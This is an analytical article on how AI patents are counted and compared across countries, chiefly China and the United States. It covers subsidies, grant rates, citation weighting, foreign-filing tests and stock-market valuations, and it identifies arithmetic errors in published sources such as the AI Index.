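Companies also build up patents without government encouragement. A computer chip may use thousands of inventions that belong to other companies, and any of those companies could sue. A chipmaker with a large portfolio can threaten to sue back, or offer the use of its own patents in exchange for the use of theirs. Once one company expands its portfolio, its competitors have a reason to do the same.

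Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The Patent Paradox Revisited*, studied 95 American semiconductor firms from 1979 to 1995. Such firms didn't rely heavily on patents to profit from their research, but their propensity to patent rose sharply from the mid-1980s. Interviews and patent data pointed to "patent portfolio races" among firms with expensive factories after American courts and lawmakers had strengthened patent rights.

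Software patents show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (Bessen and Hunt, 2007) found that most belonged to large manufacturers in industries known for strategic patenting, and only about 5 percent to software publishers. The largest owners of American AI patents include computer and electronics companies with long experience of strategic patenting, so the practice probably accounts for part of the American AI count.

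Defensive patents are especially hard to filter out. They usually protect real technical features and pass examination, and they may have counterparts abroad. An analyst can't tell from the patent record whether the owner wanted to sell a product or discourage a lawsuit, and many patents serve both purposes.

### Grant rates and examination times

Offices differ widely in the share of applications they accept, as they did in the 1970s. WIPO reports that 99 percent of the applications Australia's office processed in 2024 ended in a grant, compared with 75.5 percent in Japan and 44.9 percent in the United Kingdom. These aren't true grant rates, partly because applicants can still challenge a rejection.

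China rejected 29.6 percent of applications, the highest share among the ten large offices that WIPO compared. WIPO's other figures imply that about 62 percent ended in a grant. Near-automatic approval therefore does not explain why China grants so many patents. The high rejection rate could mean that examiners are strict, that applicants submit many weak applications, or both.

How quickly an office examines applications also affects its count of granted patents, especially in a growing field like AI. Suppose companies in two countries file equal numbers of AI applications, rising by 20 percent a year, and both offices grant the same share. One office takes two years to grant a patent and the other takes four. In any given year, the faster office is granting patents on applications filed two years more recently, so it grants 44 percent more patents (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

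China's average examination period for invention patents was 15.5 months in 2024, according to National Law Review. The Transformer's first American patent took 29 months, and the USPTO had about 1.2 million applications pending in 2024. Comparisons of recent grants will therefore tend to favour China. Counting by priority year removes this bias only once both offices have decided nearly all the applications.

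### Which counting choices help

No single choice removes all of these distortions, and some make one smaller and another larger.

| Cause of inflation | Leave out utility models | Count only grants | Group by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing subsidies | Helps where they paid for utility models | Removes rejected and abandoned applications | No help |
| Grant bonuses | Helps where they paid for utility models | No help | No help |
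| Staff targets and tax status | Helps in part | Helps if only applications earn credit | No help |
| Utility models | Removes them | No help, because offices grant them too | Little help |
| Splitting an invention | No help | No help | Helps if the filings share a priority |
| Defensive portfolios | No help | Little help | Helps with continuations |
| Easy or fast examination | Helps with the easiest grants | Makes it worse | No help |

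Counting patent families instead of applications raises China's share and lowers the American share. Applicants in China filed about half of the world's patent applications in 2024, but WIPO credits them with nearly 70 percent of patent families in 2022. The American share was about 14 percent of applications and 6.8 percent of families. Americans often file the same invention at several offices, and grouping by family merges those filings. It merges few Chinese filings because 96.7 percent of Chinese families are at a single office. Families are still the better unit for counting inventions, but they don't correct for Chinese subsidies.

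A sensible comparison of countries would at least count only invention patents, group them by family, and show applications and grants separately. If China leads on applications but not on grants, weak filings may explain the difference. If it leads on both, the analyst has to look at bonuses for granted patents, targets and the value of the patents.

### Policy or real capacity?

One view is that China's large AI patent count is mainly a product of policy. If so, the count should fall as governments withdraw rewards, and patenting should grow faster than research spending. Owners should abandon many patents soon after collecting the reward, and other companies should rarely build on them. The opposing view is that the count mostly reflects real growth in Chinese research. In that case, patenting should follow research spending and continue to grow without subsidies, and other companies should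 find the patents useful.

The record so far gives some support to both views. Utility models have fallen sharply, as the policy view predicts, while applications for invention patents have continued to rise. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, summarises the study by Fang and colleagues in *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, which argues, mainly from stock prices and citations, that the patents reflect real capacity.

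The Chinese office's lead is large enough that subsidies alone may not explain it. Fang and colleagues count only granted invention patents, which excludes utility models and rejected applications. They find that China's office granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the American office 48,197, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. If subsidies inflated the Chinese figure by 26 percent, the effect Dang and Motohashi found for 2008, the corrected figure would be about 145,000, or three times the American one. If subsidies inflated it by 60 percent, Li's estimate for applications, it would be about 115,000, or 2.4 times.

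Subsidies of that strength therefore can't explain most of the gap. But the calculation leaves out targets and tax breaks, and there is no comparable estimate of how many AI patents they added. It also applies results from before 2010 to a technology that has changed greatly since then, and it counts narrow and broad patents equally.

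## Weighting patents by citations, foreign filing and market value

AI patents vary widely in importance, as Santarlasci and colleagues show by counting the later patents that cite each one. Patent families granted from 2010 to 2023 received 7 citations on average, but the median was 2 and the maximum was 2,098. Two countries with equal patent counts could therefore own very different shares of the important inventions.

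A weighted count gives each patent a weight meant to reflect its importance, instead of counting every patent as 1. Analysts usually base the weight on citations, whether the owner sought protection abroad, or how the owner's share price responded to the patent.

### Normalising citations by year and field

The simplest citation-weighted count adds up the citations each country's patents have received. This favours older patents, which have had longer to collect citations, and fields in which patents cite each other heavily. The usual correction is:

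normalised score = citations received / average citations for patents of the same year and field

Suppose a speech recognition patent from 2015 has 12 citations, and the average for its year and field is 16. A robot control patent from 2021 has 3 citations, and the average for its year and field is 2. Dividing each patent's citations by the average gives scores of 0.75 and 1.5, so the newer patent counts for twice as much even though it has a quarter of the citations.

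The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) instead identifies the 1 percent of patents with the most citations in each year and technology, then calculates what share of a country's or company's patents belong to that group. A score of 2 means that 2 percent of its patents are in the group, twice the expected share. This method limits the influence of a single patent with thousands of citations.

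Average citations per patent are especially unreliable for places with few patents. In the data from Santarlasci and colleagues, Puerto Rico's 68 AI patents received 6,861 citations, or about 100 each, compared with 14 for the United States.

Truncation affects citations as well as patents, because the most important patents that build on a recent one may not exist yet. NCSES waits at least three years before it scores a patent, which is short given Stanford HAI's finding that most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years. NCSES's *Highly cited patents granted in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares patents from 2010 and 2021 using citations up to 2024. The 2010 patents had up to 15 calendar years to collect citations, and the 2021 patents had four. Normalising by year makes the two groups comparable on average, but it can't identify a 2021 patent that will become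 influential later.

### Citation shares in the AI Index

According to Stanford HAI, American patents received 51.9 percent of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with the American share of AI patents, 12.1 percent, but that share is for 2024 alone. Data from Santarlasci and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because both shares cover 2010 to 2023, when American applicants had about 19 percent of the patents and 47 percent of the citations.

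The gap is still large, but part of it exists because American patents are older on average and have had more time to attract citations. The American share of new AI patents peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015 and then fell as China's rose. The citation shares are not adjusted for patent age.

Stanford HAI also estimates that 19 percent of American AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 32 percent of Japanese, 35 percent of European, 42 percent of South Korean and 44 percent of Chinese patents. The estimates come from survival analysis, which allows for truncation, the shorter time that recent patents have had to be cited. For example, if 20 percent of patents receive a first citation in their first year, and 25 percent of the uncited ones old enough to follow for a second year receive one then, the estimated share still uncited after two years is 0.80 × 0.75, or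 60 percent. Patents too new to have a second year are excluded from the second-year rate, so they aren't counted as permanently uncited.

The 44 percent estimate for China may not represent the patents behind the country's current lead in patent counts well. Only older patents can show what happens after eight or ten years, and most Chinese AI patents are recent.

### Duties to cite and home bias

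American patents have long reference lists partly because the USPTO asks applicants and examiners to report all relevant earlier work. EPO examiners cite only the most relevant documents, according to Roberge. The American data contain 267 million citations and the European data 14 million, partly because there are more American patents.

To correct for long reference lists, Roberge's team divides each citation by the number of patent families that the citing family lists. An invention cited by ten families that each list 50 others therefore scores 0.2, while one cited by four families that each list five others scores 0.8.

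This correction doesn't remove home bias, the tendency of patents to cite others from the same country. Roberge still expects countries that patent heavily in the United States to score well, partly because of citation practices. This calls for some caution about NCSES's *Executive Summary*, which reports that the United States has a comparative advantage in highly cited patents across all technologies.

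The citation data from Santarlasci and colleagues show how strong home bias is in AI. The table lists citations among five economies, with patents assigned by applicant location. The last column shows each economy's foreign citations per AI patent.

| Economy receiving the citations | Total | From its own patents | From the other four | From the other four, per AI patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,042,017 | 73% | 282,701 | 3.5 |
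| China | 634,169 | 93% | 43,552 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 198,219 | 39% | 120,943 | 3.3 |
| South Korea | 119,129 | 41% | 70,612 | 1.9 |
| European Union | 119,061 | 16% | 99,563 | 6.0 |

China ranks second in total citations but last in foreign ones. American and Chinese patents mostly cite patents from their own country. Differences in technology don't easily explain this, since the two countries' AI patents overlap by 78 percent in their technical fields. Language probably matters. Santarlasci and colleagues estimate that a shared official language raises citations between two countries by about 56 percent, after accounting for factors such as distance, technical overlap and the number of AI patents in each.

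Leaving out domestic citations creates another problem, because each economy's patents are then judged by a different set of citing patents. American patents lose the citations from other American patents, which have long reference lists, while patents from other economies keep theirs from the same source. A fairer comparison of two countries uses only citations from third parties. Patents from Japan, South Korea and the European Union cited American AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times. That is 1.8 citations per American patent and 0.08 per Chinese patent. The age of the patents and the difficulty of searching Chinese documents probably account for some of this gap, but the data don't show how much.

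### Who cites whom, China or the United States?

The text of the AI Index appears to give the wrong direction for patent citations between the United States and China. Stanford HAI writes that American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. The accompanying figure gives a percentage for each country's total but not for the flow between any two countries, so readers can't confirm the claim from its numbers.

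Santarlasci and colleagues found the reverse in an earlier edition of the same data. Chinese patents cited American AI patents 137,950 times, and American patents cited Chinese AI patents 26,331 times. The two sources assign patents to countries differently, but that is unlikely to reverse a ratio of five to one, so the two countries are probably swapped in the AI Index's sentence.

Fang and colleagues reached a similar result with different data and a measure that adjusts for the number of patents available to cite. For Chinese patents, it is:

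propensity to cite the US = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

A value of 1 means that Chinese patents cite American and Chinese ones at the same rate. If Chinese patents make 300 citations to a stock of 1 million American patents and 1,000 to a stock of 2 million Chinese patents, the value is 0.0003 / 0.0005, or 0.6.

Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents drew more heavily on American technology, and American AI patents drew less on Chinese technology. Citation rates in both directions have generally risen since 2005, so Fang and colleagues found little sign that the two countries' AI research was separating.

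### Do highly cited patents have higher quality?

In 2021 the economists Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe compared common measures of patent quality. According to the summary by Santarlasci and colleagues, they found generally poor agreement between citations, stock-market reactions and renewals (whether owners keep paying the fees that keep a patent in force). No single measure can be best because quality has several dimensions. For example, a patent can be technically influential but earn its owner little, or the reverse.

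High citation scores also call for caution, because companies with many closely related patents often cite their own earlier ones. NCSES ranked owners of US patents from 2021 by the share of their patents in the top 1 percent by citations. The ammunition maker True Velocity came first, with all 37 of its patents in that group. Narrative Science, whose software turned data into written reports, had all 15 of its patents there. Self-citation may explain some of these scores, which an analyst can test by removing citations between patents with the same owner.

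Citations are useful for tracing which inventions later patents build on or resemble, but they are weaker evidence that one country's AI patents are better than another's, particularly without corrections for patent age, reference lists and home bias.

### Counting only patents filed abroad

Seeking a patent abroad adds fees, legal costs and often translation costs, so a company is likely to do it mainly for inventions it considers valuable. Counts based on foreign filing usually give a patent family a weight of 1 if it passes a foreign-filing test and 0 if it doesn't.

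| Test | What passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International family | Filings at two or more offices | A German firm can pass with filings in Germany and at the EPO |
| Triadic family | Filings at the EPO, the USPTO and Japan's office | Chinese and South Korean firms need three foreign filings, while American, Japanese and European firms need two |
| IP5 family | Filings that include the five largest offices: those three plus China's and South Korea's | Definitions differ on how many of the five a family needs |
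| PCT application | An international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty | Includes applications that never go further, and misses firms that file directly abroad |

Triadic families date from the 1990s, when the three offices covered the largest markets. Roberge explains that analysts later expanded the group to five offices as China and South Korea grew. The name "IP5" can mislead because the OECD's usual definition requires a filing at only one of the five offices and at any other office. Google's Transformer patent family would meet even a definition that required filings at all five offices.

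Foreign-filing tests reduce home bias by removing inventions that companies protect only in their own country, including many filed to meet a target or collect a subsidy. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) analyses only foreign-oriented patent families, which have at least one filing outside the applicant's home country.

A test that requires filing at two or more offices would exclude nearly all Chinese patent families across all technologies. According to WIPO, 96.7 percent of them are filed at a single office, so only about 33 of every 1,000 would remain. The share for AI could differ, so an analyst should calculate it from the selected patents before using such a test.

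Many of the inventions excluded by counting only those filed abroad could still be valuable. A company that sells traffic cameras to Chinese cities may have no reason to pay for a patent in Europe. Suppose two countries each make 1,000 equally valuable AI inventions. Companies in the country with the larger home market file 10 percent of them abroad, and companies in the other file 60 percent. Counting only inventions filed abroad leaves 100 in the first country and 600 in the second. American companies also have a large home market, so this undercount affects them too, though probably less than it affects Chinese companies.

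Triadic counts for recent years are less complete than counts of first filings because applicants who use the international (PCT) route can usually wait 30 months from the priority filing before entering national offices. PCT applications are published about 18 months after the priority filing, so they are better for tracking recent trends.

The 110,000 AI "priority patent families" that NCSES counts for 2024 are not a count of inventions filed abroad. The notes to its charts define these families as ones granted at any office in PATSTAT, so an invention patented only in China qualifies. NCSES also describes them in places as patents granted through the PCT, which is a mistake because nobody grants patents through the PCT.

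### Estimating value from share prices

A patent grant can be news to investors. If a company's shares rise more than the market when it receives a patent, part of the rise may reflect what investors think the patent is worth. The economists Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman turned this idea into a widely used method in 2017. In simplified form:

value per patent = (share-price rise attributed to the patents × company's market value) / (number of patents granted that day × (1 − expected chance of grant))

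Suppose a company worth $100 billion receives two patents on the same day. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise due to the patents is estimated with a statistical model. Here it is 0.02 percent, or $20 million. If investors already saw a 50 percent chance of each grant, the price rose by only half of the patents' value. The two patents are therefore worth an estimated $40 million, or $20 million each.

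Fang and colleagues used the existing estimates for American patents and applied the same method to listed Chinese companies. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in all seven areas of AI they studied. The premium was largest in machine learning, planning and natural language processing in the United States, and in natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to differences in market size and company valuations.

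They argue that the Chinese premium is hard to reconcile with the view that subsidies alone drive patenting. This is reasonable evidence that investors value the companies' AI work, but the method has several limits:

- It gives every patent a positive value, because it assumes that a grant never makes a company worth less. It can't identify worthless patents.
- It gives the same value to all the patents a company receives on one day, whether or not they concern AI.
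- It measures value to the owner. In China that could include help in qualifying for the lower tax rate.
- The premium compares AI patents with other patents in the same country, so it doesn't show that Chinese AI patents are as good as American ones.

The premium could also come partly from who owns AI patents. For example, a large company might own 1,000 patents worth $20 million each, half of them in AI, while a group of small companies together own 1,000 patents worth $2 million each, a tenth of them in AI. AI patents would be worth no more than other patents within either group. But across both groups, AI patents would average $17 million and other patents $8.4 million, because the large company owns most of the AI patents. Comparing AI and other patents within the same company would test for this.

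### Universities, state firms and companies without shares

The stock-price method can directly value only patents held by companies with publicly traded shares, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. This includes some state-owned companies but excludes universities. SCCEI's summary of the study nevertheless extends the premium to patents held by Chinese universities.

Market-value weights leave out owners without listed shares, which are important in China. Five of the ten largest owners of Chinese AI patents in the study are universities, and two more, Huawei and State Grid, are unlisted companies. The other three, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, are listed in Hong Kong or New York, so they count only if the sample includes exchanges outside mainland China. Nearly all of the ten largest owners of American AI patents have been listed companies.

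For universities and state firms, Fang and colleagues used citations by private companies. They divided each group's share of citations by its share of patents, then scaled the results to sum to one. For AI patents cited by private Chinese companies, the scores were 0.467 for other private companies, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.212 for universities and research institutes.

Fang and colleagues add the last two scores to get 0.533 and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private companies. The addition is misleading. If private companies cited all three groups in proportion to their patents, each group would score 0.333, and the two state-sector groups would total 0.667, which is higher than the actual 0.533.

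For each available patent, private Chinese companies cited state-owned companies about 69 percent as often as they cited other private companies (a score of 0.321 divided by 0.467). They cited universities and institutes about 45 percent as often. In the United States, where the study used only two groups, companies cited research institutions about 90 percent as often as they cited companies (0.475 / 0.525).

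Private companies' patents cite state-sector AI patents fairly often, which still counts against the claim that the state-sector patents are junk. But these results don't show that state-sector patents are more useful than private ones. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation doesn't prove the company knew of the earlier invention.

### Europe's few but well-cited patents

Santarlasci and colleagues see signs that European AI patents are of relatively high quality. Applicants in the European Union had 16,689 AI patents from 2010 to 2023, less than half of South Korea's 38,054, but the two groups of patents received about the same number of citations. European patents also received their first citation sooner than Japanese ones, and a similar share of each remained uncited.

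The European Union leads the earlier table with 6.0 foreign citations per patent, but that figure includes citations from American patents, which the American figure of 3.5 leaves out. Counting only citations from China, Japan and South Korea gives 2.8 per American patent and 2.1 per European one. Counting only those from the United States, China and South Korea gives 5.5 per European patent and 3.0 per Japanese one. European AI patents therefore seem to rank behind American ones and ahead of Japanese ones on this measure, although none of these figures is adjusted for the patents' age.

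Santarlasci and colleagues also describe Europe as an adopter of technology from elsewhere, because European patents cited American AI patents 55,021 times and European ones only 19,498 times. But there are almost five times as many American AI patents to cite. On average, European patents cited each European AI patent 1.2 times and each American one 0.7 times, so Europe has a home bias too.

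## Comparing countries: one pair of countries under several counting rules

Most published counts show China with about three to six times as many AI patents as the United States. The sources differ in the years they cover, what they count as one patent, how they define AI and how they assign a patent to a country.

### The published figures side by side

The table below starts with Stanford HAI's count for 2024. The 2023 figures combine the world total implied by the 2026 report with the national shares in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Santarlasci and colleagues used the same patents as Stanford HAI but assigned them to countries by applicant. The last two rows are WIPO's counts of generative AI patents, the earlier as reported in The Star's *China is the runaway leader in generative AI patent applications* (2024) and the later from WIPO's *Patent Trends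 Update in GenAI* (2026).

| Source | Years | Unit | AI definition | Country rule | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Granted families | Codes and keywords | Office of earliest grant | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| Stanford HAI | 2023 | Granted families | Codes and keywords | Office of earliest grant | About 84,000 | About 17,000 | 5.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023 | Granted patents | Trained classifier | Granting office | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
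| Santarlasci and colleagues | 2010–23 | Granted families | Codes and keywords | Applicant location | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
| The Star, from WIPO | 2014–23 | Published families | Generative AI only | Inventor location | Over 38,200 | Nearly 6,300 | 6.1 |
| WIPO | 2024–25 | Published families | Generative AI only | Inventor location | Over 43,000 | About 5,600 to 8,800 | 5 to 8 |

The American range in the last row is an estimate, based on the assumption that the 2024 figure was between WIPO's figures for 2023 (about 1,185 American families) and 2025 (over 4,380).

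The lowest ratio, 2.7, covers 14 years, and the United States was ahead in many of the early ones, so the ratio doesn't show that assigning patents by owner halves China's lead. About 17 percent of the patents have no recorded applicant. If they all belonged to Chinese applicants, the ratio would be 3.8.

The version of the CSET series that Our World in Data publishes ends in 2021, so it has no figure to compare with the more recent ones. The OECD's estimates for the latest years cover international applications under the PCT. Comparing countries on these estimates would probably show a smaller Chinese lead, because most Chinese applicants file only in China.

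Figures from different rows can't be meaningfully combined in one calculation. Fang and colleagues found 183,302 AI patents in China in 2023, while Stanford HAI's total for the whole world that year was about 121,000. Dividing the first by the second would give China 151 percent of the world's AI patents. A share below 100 percent calculated this way would be just as meaningless, but the error would be harder to notice.

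### Why two counts for 2023 disagree

Stanford HAI's total and growth rate for 2024 imply about 121,000 grants worldwide in 2023. The 2025 report gave a 2023 total of 122,511, so revisions between editions are too small to matter much here. China's share that year was 69.7 percent, or about 84,000 patents, and the American share was about 14 percent, or 17,000.

Fang and colleagues' count is 2.2 times the other source's for China and 2.8 times for the United States, so the ratio between the two countries depends on the source. Some difference between the sources must raise the American count more than the Chinese one.

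The definition of AI probably explains most of the difference for China. A patent counts as AI if it passes any one of Fang and colleagues' seven classifiers, and the planning classifier accepts about 14 percent of patents in each country. That share of the 895,488 patents in their Chinese data for 2023 is about 125,000, more than Stanford HAI's entire Chinese total. The same calculation gives about 32,000 for the United States, nearly twice Stanford HAI's U.S. total.

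Classifier errors could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. At the combined false positive rate of 5 percent estimated earlier, about 37,000 of the Chinese patents and 9,000 of the American ones would have been selected by mistake. Removing them would still leave about 146,000 Chinese patents and 39,000 American ones. However, the error rate could be higher for borderline patents.

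The rules for families and offices should have less effect on the Chinese count. Under Stanford HAI's rule, a Korean company's Chinese patent doesn't count towards China if the Korean office granted a patent for the same invention first, but only about 8 percent of invention patent applications at China's office came from abroad in 2025. If 8 percent of the Chinese AI patents in 2023 were foreign and all of them had an earlier grant elsewhere, removing them would leave about 168,000, still twice Stanford HAI's figure. Grouping by family could explain the remaining difference only if the typical Chinese family contained two Chinese patents, which is unlikely.

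These rules could matter much more for the United States, where about half of applications come from overseas. If half of the 48,197 American patents had an earlier grant elsewhere, about 24,000 would remain, or 1.4 times Stanford HAI's figure. If none had an earlier grant elsewhere, and family grouping had no effect, the definition would have to explain the entire 2.8-fold difference. Continuations also lower the American family count. If a 2023 patent continues an invention first patented in 2020, Fang and colleagues count it as a new patent, but Stanford HAI counts it as part of an older family.

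If the broader definition raises both countries' counts by the same factor of 2.2, applying Stanford HAI's definition would reduce the American total from 48,197 to about 22,000. The remaining difference of 5,000 would come from families and earlier grants abroad. That is plausible, but the definition may not affect both countries equally. If American applicants mention AI in their abstracts less often than Chinese applicants do, a keyword search would miss a larger share of American patents, and the definition alone could change the ratio.

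The published totals can't separate these effects. A researcher with both datasets could do so by changing one rule at a time:

1. Apply both definitions to the same patents that the two offices granted in 2023.
2. Group the selected patents into families, and remove those whose family already had a patent before 2023.
3. Move each remaining family to the office that granted it first.

The change in the ratio after each step would show how much that rule contributed. The contributions could depend somewhat on the order of the steps, so repeating the exercise in a different order would be worthwhile.

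The data from Fang and colleagues may also be incomplete. They count 227,499 American patents of all kinds for 2023, but the USPTO reports granting more than 300,000 ordinary patents that year. If the missing patents included the same share of AI patents as the rest, the American AI total would be about 64,000 and China's lead would be roughly 2.9 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1. The gap between the two sources' American figures would then be even wider.

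### Errors in the AI Index

Stanford HAI describes its methods in unusual detail, but the patent figures in its 2026 report contain several errors that readers can find with simple arithmetic.

The text gives 15,290 American patents and the chart gives 15,920. The rate per person confirms the chart's figure. At 4.68 patents per 100,000 inhabitants, 15,920 patents imply a population of 340 million, about right for 2024, while 15,290 imply 327 million, which is too low.

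The regional figures also add up to more than the world total:

| Area | AI patents granted, 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | 97,990 |
| United States | 15,920 |
| Rest of the world | 13,660 |
| Europe | 3,890 |
| India | 530 |
| **Sum of the areas** | **131,990** |
| **Published world total** | **131,121** |

The areas add up to about 870 more patents than the world total, a difference of 0.7 percent. Duplicate records may be the reason. Stanford HAI says in a footnote to the report's appendix that duplicates occasionally remain within a family, and that it removes them separately for each chart. A family with duplicate records at two offices could therefore count once in the world total and once for each country. China's share is similar either way, at 74.2 percent of the sum of the areas (the published figure) and 74.7 percent of the world total.

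The third error is more serious for anyone who quotes the text. The text gives South Korea's rate per person as "14.3%", but the chart shows 14.31 patents per 100,000 inhabitants. A rate of 14.3 percent would mean one new AI patent for every seven South Koreans, or more than 7 million in a year. The text makes the same mistake for Luxembourg and China.

The report's examples of AI patents could also mislead readers. Two of the three have numbers ending in "A" or "A1", which identify published applications. In China or the United States, a granted patent's number would end in a "B" code. Someone who looked up these numbers would find the application as the company first wrote it, not the claims the office approved.

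Fang and colleagues' paper has a similar inconsistency. It says that China's patent office grants about twice as many AI patents as the American office. But its own figures show 3.8 times as many in 2023 and nearly equal totals for 2010 to 2023, with 651,629 granted in China and 659,504 in the United States.

None of these errors changes which country is ahead in 2024, but they could still end up in a speech or a newspaper. A reader can catch most of them by adding up the parts, recalculating the percentages and comparing the text with the charts.

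### Totals, rates per person and shares

South Korea can rank first, second or third among three countries, depending on how an analyst presents the same AI patents.

| Measure, 2024 | China | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted | 97,990 | About 7,400 | 15,920 |
| AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants | 6.95 | 14.31 | 4.68 |
| AI patents as a share of all patents granted | About 9% | About 6% | About 5% |

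The first two rows use Stanford HAI's figures, with the Korean total calculated from the country's per-capita rate and a population of 51.7 million. The last row divides the AI totals by all the patents each office grants. China granted 1.04 million invention patents in 2024. The figures for South Korea (130,000) and the United States (320,000) are rounded and close to recent levels.

The total shows how much of the world's AI patenting a country accounts for. A company that wants to know how many patents it might infringe needs this figure, whatever the country's population. South Korea comes third because China and the United States are much larger.

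The rate per person shows how much a country patents for its size. South Korea's rate is twice China's and three times that of the United States. The rate is suited to studying how intensively countries invent, but the people whose patents are counted must also be the people counted in the population. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to AI per million people* (2026) divides first filings in a country by that country's population. Foreign companies can add to a country's filings without adding to its population, which probably also explains Luxembourg's high rank in the AI Index.

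South Korea's high rate doesn't depend on that problem. The applicant totals from Santarlasci and colleagues for 2010 to 2023 give South Korea about 74 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 29 for Japan, 24 for the United States and 16 for China. The Cayman Islands and Barbados would rank above South Korea, mainly because companies register there. China has a higher rate than the United States when patents are counted by office in 2024, but a lower rate when they are counted by applicant from 2010 to 2023.

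AI's share of a country's patents shows how concentrated its patenting is on AI. The share can rise even if AI patenting doesn't. If a country grants 1,000 AI patents and 19,000 others, the share is 5 percent. If the others then fall to 9,000 while AI patents stay at 1,000, the share doubles to 10 percent.

The shares in the table are rough, because Stanford HAI's AI totals exclude patents that another office granted first, while the totals for all patents include them. This probably lowers the American share most. Fang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by counting both AI patents and all patents at the same office. They find that AI made up 20.5 percent of Chinese grants and 21.2 percent of American grants in 2023. By this measure, China had more AI patents because it had more patents overall.

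This comparison is also less sensitive to missing data. If a database lacks a random quarter of American patents, the American AI total falls by a quarter, but AI's share of American patents stays the same.

### A procedure for checking a comparison

An author can follow these steps before publishing a comparison, and a reader can use them to check one.

1. **State the question.** "Who leads in AI patents?" is too vague to answer. "Where do the inventors of new AI patents live?" and "Whose companies own the AI patents granted since 2010?" are specific enough.
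2. **Match the country rule to the question.** Use inventor location for research, applicant location for ownership and every office of filing for protection. Office of first filing or earliest grant is a fallback for when the database lacks the people and companies.
3. **Name the unit, year and definition.** "AI patents in 2024" could mean applications or grants, single patents or families. The year could be that of first filing, publication or grant. The sentence should also say who selected the patents and how.
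4. **Run two alternatives.** Change one choice at a time, starting with the ones most likely to alter the result. For China and the United States, these are the definition of AI, the country rule and whether to count inventions protected only at home.
5. **Report only what survives.** If one country leads under every reasonable choice but the size of the lead varies, report the lead and the range. If the order changes, say which choice changes it.

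India shows why the second step matters. Stanford HAI credits India with about 530 AI patents in 2024. NCSES (2026), which assigns patent families by the inventors' residence, counts 954, even though its world total is smaller, at about 110,000. Indian engineers who work for foreign companies probably explain part of the difference, since another country's office may grant their patents first. Incomplete Indian records in PATSTAT probably explain another part, since they distort a count by office more than a count by residence.

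A reader often can't recount the patents under other rules, but can usually look for a second source that made different choices. If the two sources agree, the finding is stronger, provided they don't share data. For example, a reader can use Santarlasci and colleagues' results to check Stanford HAI's country rule but not its definition of AI, because both sources use the same selection of patents.

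### Does China hold three quarters of the world's AI patents?

Stanford HAI's 74.2 percent is easily misread to mean that China holds three quarters of the world's AI patents. The 69.7 percent in the 2025 edition was China's share of the patents granted in 2023 alone, but Voronoi, a website for data graphics, cited that edition when it wrote that China "has accumulated 70% of global AI patents".

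The word "holds" suggests ownership of all existing patents, so the right count would be of patents still in force, grouped by applicant location. Stanford HAI's figure instead covers one year's grants, grouped by the office of earliest grant, whoever owns them.

Counting by owner gives China a much lower share. In the data from Santarlasci and colleagues, Chinese applicants had 53 percent of the AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 for which the applicant is known. If every patent with a missing applicant were Chinese, the share would be about 61 percent. Adding Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 raises that upper limit only to about 64 percent. These counts include lapsed patents, so they don't measure exactly what each country holds today.

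A count using a different definition of AI supports the same conclusion. Fang and colleagues counted slightly fewer AI patents granted by China's office than by the American office from 2010 to 2023. China would therefore have less than half of the two offices' combined total, and a smaller share once other countries were added.

According to WIPO, China had about 76 percent of the generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, which is close to Stanford HAI's figure of three quarters. WIPO's count covers a narrower technology, includes applications as well as grants, and assigns families by inventor location. The agreement between the two counts suggests that China's large share of recent patents is not just a result of assigning patents to the office of earliest grant.

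China's share would probably fall sharply in a count of inventions protected in more than one country. WIPO found 3,297 such patent families in generative AI in 2025, about 9 percent of the total, but doesn't say how many were Chinese. Its other figures imply that China had roughly 24,000 to 30,000 generative AI families that year. Across all technologies, 3.3 percent of Chinese families are international. If the same rate held for generative AI, China would have about 800 to 1,000 international families, between a quarter and a third of the 3,297. The true figure could be higher if Chinese generative AI companies file abroad more than other Chinese applicants, and some recent families will gain foreign filings later.

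The original sentence is therefore inaccurate as a statement about ownership or about all existing AI patents. An accurate version would be "In 2024, China's patent office was the first to grant about 74 percent of the inventions that Stanford HAI classified as AI." A safer statement for a general reader would be that China now produces several times as many new AI patents a year as the United States, and that most of the Chinese patents are protected only in China.
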